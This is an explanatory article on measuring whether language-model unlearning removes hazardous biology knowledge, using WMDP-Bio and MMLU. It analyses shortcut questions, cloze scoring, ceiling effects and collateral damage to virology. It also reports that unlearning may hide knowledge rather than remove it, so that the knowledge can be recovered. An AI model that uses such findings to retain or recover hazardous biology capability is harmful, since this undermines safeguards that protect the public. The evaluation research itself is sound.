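# Testing whether a language model has lost hazardous biology knowledge and kept the rest: WMDP-Bio and many-shot MMLU

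## Why does unlearning need two tests?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Researchers have tried it on language models, the programs behind chatbots, to remove private details, copyrighted books and, more recently, knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. An attempt can fail by leaving the dangerous knowledge in place or by removing other knowledge with it, so researchers usually report an unlearned model's scores on two exams, one to check for each failure. In work on hazardous biology, the most common pair is WMDP-Bio, where the score should fall, and MMLU, where it should not.

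### From deleting records to removing a subject

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed a way to make learning systems forget individual pieces of data in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted to help people who wanted their personal data removed, operators of malware detectors that an attacker had fed false samples, and users whose recommendations were spoiled by a few wrong entries. After a deletion, they wrote, the system should run "as if the data had never existed". Retraining without the unwanted data achieves that, but slowly. One detector of malicious JavaScript took more than a day to retrain to forget a single bad sample. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended only on a few sums over the training samples. To forget a sample, they subtracted its share from each sum and recomputed the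 model, which took less than a second.

Privacy law made work on unlearning urgent. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Lawyers still dispute whether that right applies to a model trained on the data, but researchers commonly assume that it does. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making AI Forget You* that for many standard models, full retraining is the only way to remove one person's data completely, and that it often takes too much computation to be practical. Their faster deletion methods covered k-means, a simple technique for grouping data points.

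A large language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find one training example in those weights and delete it like a row in a database.

Unlearning requests have also changed. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) distinguishes making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents from making it produce nothing about a certain topic. The second goal usually comes without a list of documents to remove. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the statement that Joe Biden is the US president. It appeared in far too many news articles, books and casual messages to collect, and it is unclear whether a model that unlearns Biden should also unlearn the colour of his cat.

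Hazardous biology is also hard to separate from related knowledge, and the boundary matters more here because knowledge that could help an attacker also serves medicine and defence. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed ability by recombining harmless facts it still has. They consider privacy deletion the most workable use of unlearning because its target is a set of identifiable records.

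A developer can show that a single record has been removed by pointing to how the models were trained. For example, the developer can split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and answer a deletion request by retraining only the model that was trained on the record. Liu writes that "the algorithm is the proof", because the record was never used to train the other models and is left out when the affected one is retrained. No comparable argument is available for a whole field of knowledge scattered through trillions of words, so someone has to test what the changed model can still do.

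### The never-learned ideal

Researchers kept the old standard of success when they moved to the new problem. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if the hazardous material had never been in its training data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let D be the training data, D_f the part to forget, D_r the rest, and A the training procedure. The original model is A(D), and the reference model, which never learned the material, is A(D_r). Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model and the reference model to follow the same probability distribution over those choices, and agreement on a finite list of questions is not enough to meet that requirement.

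Hardly anyone can check this directly. Training the reference model means paying for a second full training run, and for a topic like hazardous virology it isn't obvious which texts belong in D_f. In a rare exception, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained fairly small models from scratch after filtering suspect biology texts out of the data.

The ideal is still useful because an exam can test for its consequences. A model that saw D_r but never saw D_f should do badly on questions that depend on D_f and as well as ever on everything else. Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule for passing, which requires that what remains of the target lie below one threshold, that the abilities worth keeping lie above another, and that change to unrelated matters stay within a limit. All the conditions must hold together, and the evaluator must fix the thresholds before looking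 at the results. Exam scores can roughly stand in for these quantities.

### Two worthless models with one excellent score each

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to making biological weapons. It is the forget test, so researchers want unlearning to lower the model's score on it.

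MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Researchers use it as the retain test and interpret a drop in the score as collateral damage, meaning the loss of knowledge that unlearning was not supposed to remove.

Each question in WMDP-Bio and MMLU has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scores 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU. If all its weights were replaced with random numbers, the model could not produce a sentence, but its WMDP-Bio score would fall to about 25%, so the forget test alone would count this as successful unlearning. Only the retain test, MMLU, would reveal the damage, because that score would also fall to about 25%.

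A model can score well on MMLU without any unlearning. Zephyr-7B scores 58.1% before unlearning, which no unlearning method can be expected to improve on, but it still has all its hazardous knowledge.

Real methods land somewhere between these two. Li and colleagues published a method called RMU along with the benchmark and compared it on Zephyr-7B with three older ones, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
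|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Random weights (expected) | about 25 | about 25 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 |

SSD lowered the hazard score by 13.5 points and the general score by 17.4, so it did more damage to the knowledge it should have spared than to its target. Judged by the hazard score alone, it would have looked like a modest success. SSD and SCRUB began as methods for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues adapted them for the comparison, so the results are better evidence of what imprecise unlearning looks like than of the best those methods could do.

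The table suggests that the amount of hazardous knowledge a model loses doesn't reliably predict how much general knowledge it loses, so both have to be measured. SCRUB beat SSD on both scores, and LLMU lost over 13 points of MMLU while barely changing WMDP-Bio. Xu and colleagues describe a similar irregularity within a single method, NPO, on a different benchmark. As experimenters gave more weight to preserving other knowledge, forgetting and preservation both improved at first, and only later did forgetting get worse. There is often a real trade-off, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a clear one when comparing methods on WMDP and MMLU, but the amount of general knowledge lost for a given amount of forgetting varies.

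### How a model sits a multiple-choice exam

WMDP-Bio and MMLU use the same format, which an invented and harmless question can illustrate:

> Which of these animals lays eggs?
> A. Otter
> B. Platypus
> C. Badger
> D. Seal
> Answer:

A testing program sends this text to the model, usually under a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares only four of these tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.55, C 0.09 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.25 spread over all other tokens. The program records B and marks it correct. Li and colleagues used this method, called option-letter scoring, for both exams. The score is the percentage of questions on which the program records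 the right letter.

A model can't decline to answer under this procedure. One that would refuse the question in conversation still assigns a probability to each of the four letters, and one is normally the largest, even if all four are tiny. The model doesn't have to explain its choice either. The exam measures a preference among four letters, which is good evidence of knowledge when it is right far more often than chance, but not of what the model would write in response to an open question.

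WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, each with four options and one right answer, so random guessing gets about 25% of them right, or about 318. This is the chance level. The standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model that guesses at random will score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. A broken model that answers A to every question will also score near 25%, provided the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. A score of zero would be strange and not reassuring, because a model that avoids the right answer every time must have some way of telling which one it is.

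The testing program can also put solved examples, called shots, before the question. The egg question above is zero-shot when sent alone. In a five-shot version, it follows five other questions, each shown with its options and correct letter. A many-shot prompt has dozens of solved examples or more. The examples don't change the model's weights or carry over to the next prompt, but they show the model what sort of answer should follow and may carry some information about the subject. Li and colleagues ran both WMDP and MMLU zero-shot. Many-shot MMLU puts the same retain questions after many solved examples, so its scores are not necessarily comparable with theirs.

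### Who uses the scores

Most people who use the two tests together are researchers comparing unlearning methods. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which is that lower WMDP accuracy means stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy means better preservation of other knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) likewise includes MMLU only to detect collateral damage.

Developers have also used the hazard test without any unlearning, as one of several measurements before a release. Mistakes are hardest to undo when a model's weights are released openly, because anyone can download and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the decision to make such a release, for a model that writes and reasons about code. Its tests included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, along with others on laboratory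 protocols and virology. Meta compared the model with three capable open models that were already available, found that it did no better across the chemical and biological tests, and released the weights. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also lists a WMDP test under biological and chemical capabilities. Neither developer needed a retain test, because neither was checking whether unlearning had damaged the model's other knowledge.

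Li and colleagues propose a form of restricted access in which the public uses an unlearned model through the developer's own servers, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. A developer can use both test scores to judge this plan. If the WMDP-Bio score stays high, the public version still has the knowledge the developer meant to withhold, and if the MMLU score has dropped a long way, ordinary users get a model that is worse in subjects unrelated to weapons.

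## What does WMDP-Bio measure, and how good a proxy is it?

An exam on how to build a biological weapon would itself help attackers, so WMDP-Bio instead tests related knowledge that a weapon-builder would also need. This is why the benchmark has "proxy" in its name. How much a score is worth depends on how closely knowledge of the tested material correlates with the dangerous kind. It also depends on whether a model needs that knowledge to pick the right answer, and for a good share of the questions it may not.

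### Writing an exam that is safe to publish

According to Li and colleagues, developers before WMDP tested for hazardous abilities privately and on a few narrow scenarios, so outside researchers had no public test to develop unlearning methods against. A group of academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP as a public alternative, at a cost of more than $200,000. The older version of their paper has 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and presents an unlearning method called CUT. The newer version has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU. The 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and the scores quoted from the paper come from the newer version.

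The experts began with a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. In biology, the attacker plans an attack (ideation), finds the blueprint of a harmful agent (design), makes it (build), measures its properties (test), revises the design based on the results (learn) and then releases the agent. Li and colleagues focused on agents that could spread from person to person and start a pandemic, because they expect advances in bioengineering to add most to that danger. A smaller number of questions cover lethal agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax.

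The questions cover the chain unevenly. The paper describes subject areas for every stage except design, and it covers release mostly through questions on the history of biological weapons, because the writers chose to add nothing further on releasing pandemic agents. Of the questions, 228 deal with dual-use virology (virology that can serve both medicine and attack), 233 with research on enhanced pathogens, 228 with viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy), and 135 with ways access to dangerous agents might widen. The other 449 cover either reverse genetics (the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material) or the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism.

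Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, labelled green, yellow and red. Green is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, and a model should keep it. Red is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as instructions for producing smallpox, so a public exam cannot contain it. WMDP-Bio tests yellow knowledge, which is expert knowledge that has legitimate uses but would also help an attacker. The question writers looked for yellow knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of something red, reasoning that a model without it could not supply the red knowledge either. They also favoured offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge, such as biosafety rules, so that a model could unlearn the tested material without becoming useless to defenders.

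At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts then judged every biology and chemistry question for sensitivity. Lawyers helped check the whole set against United States export controls. The writers think publishing the remaining material is unlikely to add much risk, and an unskilled person could find some of it using ordinary online sources. Each precaution made the exam safer to publish but also a slightly worse proxy for hazardous knowledge.

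### The check against 122 withheld questions

During the review, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private test set. They then tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy was similar to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so they concluded that WMDP-Bio is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

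The result is evidence against the worry that unlearning removes the content of the published questions but leaves related, more sensitive knowledge untouched. It is weak evidence for anything broader, because Li and colleagues tested only one small model and one unlearning method. With only 122 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of between eight and nine points, so "similar" scores could differ by a fair amount. Similar scores were also easy to get after unlearning, since any model that had become very bad at expert virology in general would score near chance on both sets of questions.

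The two sets of questions are also similar, because the same project wrote both from the same threat model and in the same format. The forget corpus (the texts that tell the unlearning method what to remove) includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, and some of the withheld questions may have come from those papers too. Li and colleagues cite the check as a demonstration that lower-scoring models are "less capable for malicious use", but this claims more than the check shows. They compared scores on the two sets of questions and did not test what people could do with the model's help.

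### Answering without seeing the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that a person who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. This probably works because, as often happens in exams, the question writers phrased the correct option more carefully and so made it longer.

To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the four answer options for each question without the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably didn't get its score by memorising the published exam, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

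All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the exam. With random guessing, all three would be right on about 20. If each model kept its actual success rate but its successes were independent of the others', all three would be right on about 179, so something about these questions reveals the answer. O'Brien and colleagues call them shortcut questions. Removing them leaves 868 questions, a harder version of the exam called the robust subset.

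Some of the 405 shortcut questions probably still require biology. If four options state that bats are birds, that seals breathe through gills, that the platypus lays eggs and that otters are reptiles, someone who knows some zoology can pick the correct one without seeing the question. Several of the published shortcut questions seem to be answerable in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing biology helps on these questions. Their filtered models, which had never seen most of the relevant texts, trailed the unfiltered one by 17 and 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only about 9 on the others. If surface clues explained everything, filtering out biology should have made little difference to the shortcut questions. Yet the filtered models still answered about half of them correctly, so surface clues probably help a good deal.

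The robust subset can still include guessable questions, because a question stays in it if two of the three models guessed correctly and the third did not.

### Taking the options away

A more thorough remedy is cloze scoring, in which the model never sees a list of options. The testing program gives it only the question, and then measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. For the question "Which of these animals lays eggs?", the program would work out the probability of "Otter", then of "Platypus", and so on, in four separate runs. If q is the question and an answer consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, its score is

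(1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

and the program takes the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. The division by n matters because every extra token makes an answer less probable, and without it short answers would nearly always win.

Some questions make no sense in this form, for instance those with "all of the above" among the options or those that ask which of several statements is best. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model, OpenAI's o3, pick these out. It found 197, which left 1,076. They then scored their own unfiltered model and several other small open ones on each version of the exam:

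| Model | All 1,273 (%) | 405 shortcut questions (%) | 868 robust questions (%) | 1,076 cloze questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Llama 3.1 scores 26 points lower on the cloze version than on the full exam. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The questions with shortcuts may simply be easier, in which case removing them would lower scores even if no model used the shortcuts. Cloze scoring also penalizes models that know the fact but would word it differently from the examiner. The full exam therefore probably overstates what a model knows, and the cloze version probably understates it. The choice between them can change which model looks more knowledgeable, since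 Llama 3.1 beats Tulu-3 on the full exam but loses to it on the cloze questions.

Smaller changes to the exam affect the total score less. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It scored 85.2% on WMDP-Bio and 80.1% on a separate 811-question version with paraphrased wording. Reordering the options shifted the total by at most 1.3 points, but 10.6% of the questions got a different answer in at least one arrangement. Repeating identical prompts changed only 2.4% of answers. The total score is therefore more stable than the individual answers, so a list of the questions a model "forgot" is less reliable than its percentage score.

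### What follows from a low score

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score on WMDP-Bio probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

If nobody has tried to make a model fail the exam, it is reasonable to infer from a low score that the model lacks the knowledge. A low score could also mean that the model has had little practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training two of their models, one filtered and one unfiltered, on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's low score.

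Scores from unlearned models are harder to interpret, partly because researchers usually treat chance, 25%, as the target. A model that had never seen the hazardous material but could still read could use clues in the questions and answers to score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the closest available to that ideal, scored about 40% on the full exam. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, which is lower than that and far lower than the 46% achievable by always choosing the longest answer. The comparison is rough because the models differ and not every model exploits answer length. Still, a score very close to chance may be a sign that unlearning has disrupted how the model processes biology questions, in addition to removing any facts.

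WMDP-Bio may also contain harmless questions that a model should still be able to answer after unlearning. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 questions from WMDP's cybersecurity part and judged 20 of them harmless. The paper's model scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and fell to chance on the other 108, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. The paper suggests that the score after successful unlearning would actually be higher, because the harmless questions tended to be more basic. The 30% figure can't be applied to WMDP-Bio without a similar review of its questions, but the same reasoning would apply to any harmless ones found there.

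If WMDP's questions test knowledge that isn't in the forget corpus, a model's score could stay high through no fault of the unlearning method. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method, searched the corpus for long words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the WMDP-Bio answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. Many of the matches were coincidences of vocabulary, and the paper concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge from outside the corpus. The evidence for this is much clearer for cybersecurity than for biology, where a word count can't separate real overlap from accidental overlap. Li and colleagues would answer that the mismatch is partly intentional, since they want methods that remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it.

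Even when a low score reflects ignorance, the exam samples only some topics, and the experts deliberately left out the most sensitive ones. A model that lacks knowledge may also still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It is also unclear whether unlearning destroys knowledge or only hides it, and Li and colleagues themselves suspect that RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

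### What follows from a high score

Work in cybersecurity suggests that a model can score high on WMDP while posing very little practical danger. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut a small model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, while its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers concluded that they had mostly taught the model to refuse, and that an attacker who already had a few candidate answers could still use it to choose among them. Multiple-choice exams are therefore useful for testing whether knowledge is still there, but misleading as a measure of the help an ordinary user would get.

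A common objection to WMDP-Bio is that most would-be attackers would struggle more to get equipment and materials than to get knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and commercial laboratory services may weaken those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They add that knowing about more harmful agents raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are fair reasons to test for knowledge, but they don't make a knowledge score an estimate of risk.

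### Current scores and the ceiling

When Li and colleagues published the benchmark, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio, and they used that score as an upper bound. Small, cheap models now reach that level. In Meta's report of May 2026, four open models scored between 78.1% and 86.4%, give or take about two points. JEV scored 85.2% in September, when Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares paid 57 cents to send it 19,060 queries. xAI reports 90.9% for Grok 4.5. Small differences between these figures mean little because the test conditions varied. Meta, for example, let the models it tested reason at length before answering, whereas Li and colleagues used option-letter scoring.

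Scores this high make it hard to use WMDP-Bio to decide whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, because they have hardly any room left to rise. They are less of a problem when testing whether a model has forgotten the material, and they make partial unlearning easier to see because the score has further to fall. Zephyr-7B started only 39 points above chance, while a model that starts at 91% is 66 points above it.

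Still, because of the ceiling, two models that score 86% may know very different amounts about subjects that the exam omits or tests only at an easier level. If unlearning brings both down to 35%, it will look equally successful on both, even though the model that knew more could have far more left. A strong model may also work out an answer from general biology after losing the specific fact, especially if the tester lets it reason first.

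The WMDP-Bio questions have been public since March 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this kind of contamination can make models look more capable than they are. In an unlearning experiment, contamination could also exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge was removed. If a model had memorised some of the answers, it might lose those but retain its knowledge of the underlying biology, and its lower score would look like a loss of hazardous knowledge.

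### Comparison with tests of laboratory help

Several newer exams come closer to what an attacker would want from an assistant, which is help when an experiment goes wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is about troubleshooting virology experiments. The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with dangerous human pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers general molecular biology. Their questions can have several right answers, so guessing pays less than it does on WMDP-Bio. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail and explain it in its own words. Meta ran all of them on the same four models:

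| | WMDP-Bio (%) | VCT, text only (%) | HPCT (%) | MBCT (%) | BioLP-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 12.5 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 17.7 |
| Human experts | – | 22.0 | 31.0 | 33.0 | – |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead on VCT and 9 ahead on BioLP-Bench. Some of the gaps in the table could be noise, because the practical exams are short and have margins of error of six to nine points on VCT, HPCT and MBCT. The gap on BioLP-Bench is well outside its margin of about three points. WMDP-Bio can evidently fail to show a difference in practical skill between two models with similar amounts of factual knowledge.

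Human experts score in the twenties on the practical exams, VCT and HPCT, and all four models match or beat them, within the margin of error, so the models' low percentages are not reassuring. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 scores 65.5% on VCT, though on a version that includes images, unlike the one Meta used. Grok 4.5 scores less than 5 points higher than the best of Meta's four models on WMDP-Bio, but about 25 points higher on VCT. xAI nonetheless describes Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as below its threshold for concern and of limited benefit to someone already trained. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still includes WMDP, now as one of seven biology and chemistry tests.

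JEV did as well on WMDP-Bio as the best of Meta's open models, even though it can't write a sentence of advice, so a high score evidently doesn't require that ability. On six practical research tasks from the LAB-Bench collection, however, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares measured JEV's scores at 36.6% to 61.8%.

Written troubleshooting exams are proxies too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a leading model that scored 43.8% on troubleshooting where experts scored 22.1%, but cautions that success on written tasks may not predict what happens at a laboratory bench. These exams are also less practical for unlearning research, because many small open models score too near the bottom of a test like BioLP-Bench before unlearning for a drop to be visible. On WMDP-Bio, even a model with 7 billion parameters starts with a high enough score to show a drop.

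## What does MMLU show about retained knowledge, and what does it miss?

If a model's MMLU score stays about the same after unlearning, the model probably still knows about as much as before across a wide range of school and university subjects. But the overall score is a poor measure of knowledge in any single subject. Unlearning hazardous biology does the most damage to related areas of biology, which make up so little of the exam that a model can lose most of its knowledge of virology while its average score barely changes.

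### Fifty-seven subjects and one average

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a test of what language models learn from their training text. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects cover the humanities, the social sciences, and science and mathematics, plus a mixed group that includes medicine and accounting. Some fields appear at more than one level. Biology, for example, has a high school section and a college section.

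MMLU has five solved examples per subject for use in prompts, and a validation set of 1,540 questions that lets researchers tune their settings without using the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues count 14,079 test questions, with at least 100 in every subject. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, count 14,042 in the public version. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 89.8%, based partly on top results from the real exams and partly on guesswork.

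MMLU became the usual retain test largely because it is convenient. It has the same format as WMDP-Bio, so researchers can run both with one program. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice over written answers because it is easy to mark automatically. MMLU's breadth also helps, because nobody knows in advance which knowledge an unlearning method will damage. The test is also familiar, and Mai and Liang note in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that evaluations of virtually all language models report it prominently.

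### How a 25-point loss disappears

Each subject affects the overall score in proportion to its number of questions. Virology has 166 of the 14,042, or 1.18%. If unlearning cuts a model's virology score from 50% to 25%, which is no better than guessing, the overall score falls by

(166 / 14,042) × 25 ≈ 0.30 percentage points

A model's score would fall from 58.1% to 57.8%. The margin of error at that score is about 0.8 points, so most readers would take the change for noise. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after is more precise than that margin suggests, but the average still wouldn't show that the lost correct answers all came from one subject. Giving the 57 subjects equal weight would hardly help, since the score would still fall by only 0.44 points.

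Other subjects count for far more. Professional law has 1,534 questions and moral scenarios has 895, together 17% of the exam, so the same 25-point loss in those two would lower the overall score by 4.3 points. The overall score is therefore much more sensitive to lost knowledge of American law than to lost knowledge of virology, although a method aimed at biological weapons is much more likely to damage knowledge of virology.

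### What RMU removed, subject by subject

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, and they published separate scores for a few neighbouring MMLU subjects. The two closest to biosecurity are college biology and virology:

| Model | College biology before (%) | College biology after (%) | Virology before (%) | Virology after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
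| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 | 63.2 | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 88.9 | 84.0 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 |

College biology scores fell only slightly. Zephyr-7B went from 98 right answers out of 144 to 91, a drop of about five percentage points. That is within the margin of error of about eight points for so few questions, although all three models did get slightly worse. Virology scores fell much more. Zephyr-7B went from 87 right answers out of 166 to 43. It and Yi-34B ended up at chance level, while Mixtral's score fell but stayed above chance.

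Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by one point. Virology accounts for 0.31 points of that drop. Computer security, which has 100 questions, accounts for another 0.14 because the model's score there fell by 20 points. With the small losses in college biology and college computer science, these four subjects account for about half of the overall drop but contain only 3.6% of the questions.

RMU was still more selective than the older methods in the same comparison. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD lowered Zephyr-7B's college biology score by 14 to 22 points and its virology score by 12 to 15. Their damage to general biology was similar to or greater than their damage to virology, the subject nearest the target.

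### Is lost virology collateral damage?

Li and colleagues count the virology loss as a failure of precision and write that RMU "unlearns too much". They describe the virology in MMLU as introductory, which puts it closer to the general biology they want models to keep. Some of its questions have little to do with how viruses work. One is about preventing Ebola outbreaks, and others are about describing a pandemic. Nurses and students have good reasons to want answers to these questions.

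Comparison with a model that never learned the hazardous material also supports describing the loss as damage. A model trained without papers on enhancing pathogens would still have read textbooks and encyclopedia articles about viruses, so it should do better than guessing.

There is also a case for removing some introductory virology. WMDP-Bio was designed to test knowledge that leads towards something more dangerous, and introductory virology leads towards that knowledge in turn. If a model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless facts, as Barez and colleagues warn, it may be able to recover the hazardous knowledge when all the basics are left in place. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) conclude that some damage to neighbouring knowledge is unavoidable, because a clean removal would have to include those harmless facts. Li and colleagues' plan to let approved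 virologists use the original model would also soften the loss.

This argument may justify losing some of the 166 questions, but it is too broad to justify losing all of them, because an attacker also needs genetics and cell biology, which hardly anyone proposes removing from a public model. RMU's retain corpus was Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, so the method had few examples of ordinary virology to preserve. The loss did not follow from a decision about where the boundary should lie. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain corpus of general biology papers, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because text close to the target risked reteaching the model what RMU was removing. A developer could settle the matter by reading the virology questions before unlearning and marking the ones the model may lose.

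### A score for neighbouring subjects

The obvious remedy for dilution is a second MMLU score that covers only subjects close to the target. Li and colleagues did something similar in a side experiment where they unlearned parts of MMLU itself. When they removed physics, they checked mathematics separately, and when they removed economics, they checked econometrics. For hazardous biology, a near-domain score should include these ten subjects, listed with the number of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues found when they checked 100 from each:

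| MMLU subject | Test questions | Faulty among 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| High school biology | 310 | 5 |
| Nutrition | 306 | 2 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 1 |
| Human aging | 223 | 12 |
| College medicine | 173 | 4 |
| Virology | 166 | 57 |
| College biology | 144 | 2 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 1 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 |

Together they have 2,094 questions, or 14.9% of the exam. A 25-point loss in virology lowers their combined score by 2.0 points, compared with 0.3 for the full exam. A 2.0-point drop is still easy to overlook, so the virology score is worth reporting separately as well. This takes little extra work because testing software such as Inspect Evals' *MMLU* lets the user select subjects.

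Scores on individual subjects can mislead, because the correct answers are not always spread evenly over the four letters. According to the counts in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), D is correct for 58 of the 173 college medicine questions. A broken model that always answered D would score 34% on that subject, which a reader might mistake for remaining medical knowledge.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, show how much a near-domain score can reveal. They moved hazardous biology into removable parts of three open models, deleted those parts, and used a light round of RMU on what remained. They then split MMLU into ten biology and health subjects, with 15% of the questions, and the other 47:

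| Model | Biology and health before (%) | Biology and health after (%) | Other subjects before (%) | Other subjects after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

The overall scores fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points, and biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models lost mainly neighbouring knowledge and little general ability. That is a fair reading, but a loss of 20 points or more across biology and health is serious in a model that people may ask about their health. Ordinary RMU did about as much damage on Gemma 4, where it lowered the WMDP-Bio score to a similar level and left the biology and health score at 60.4%, almost the same as their method did.

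Some of the loss was probably not permanent. Biology and health scores rose by 6 to 9 points after further training on general instructions from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material. Scores in the other subjects rose by less than one point. The models apparently still had some knowledge that they had been unable to use.

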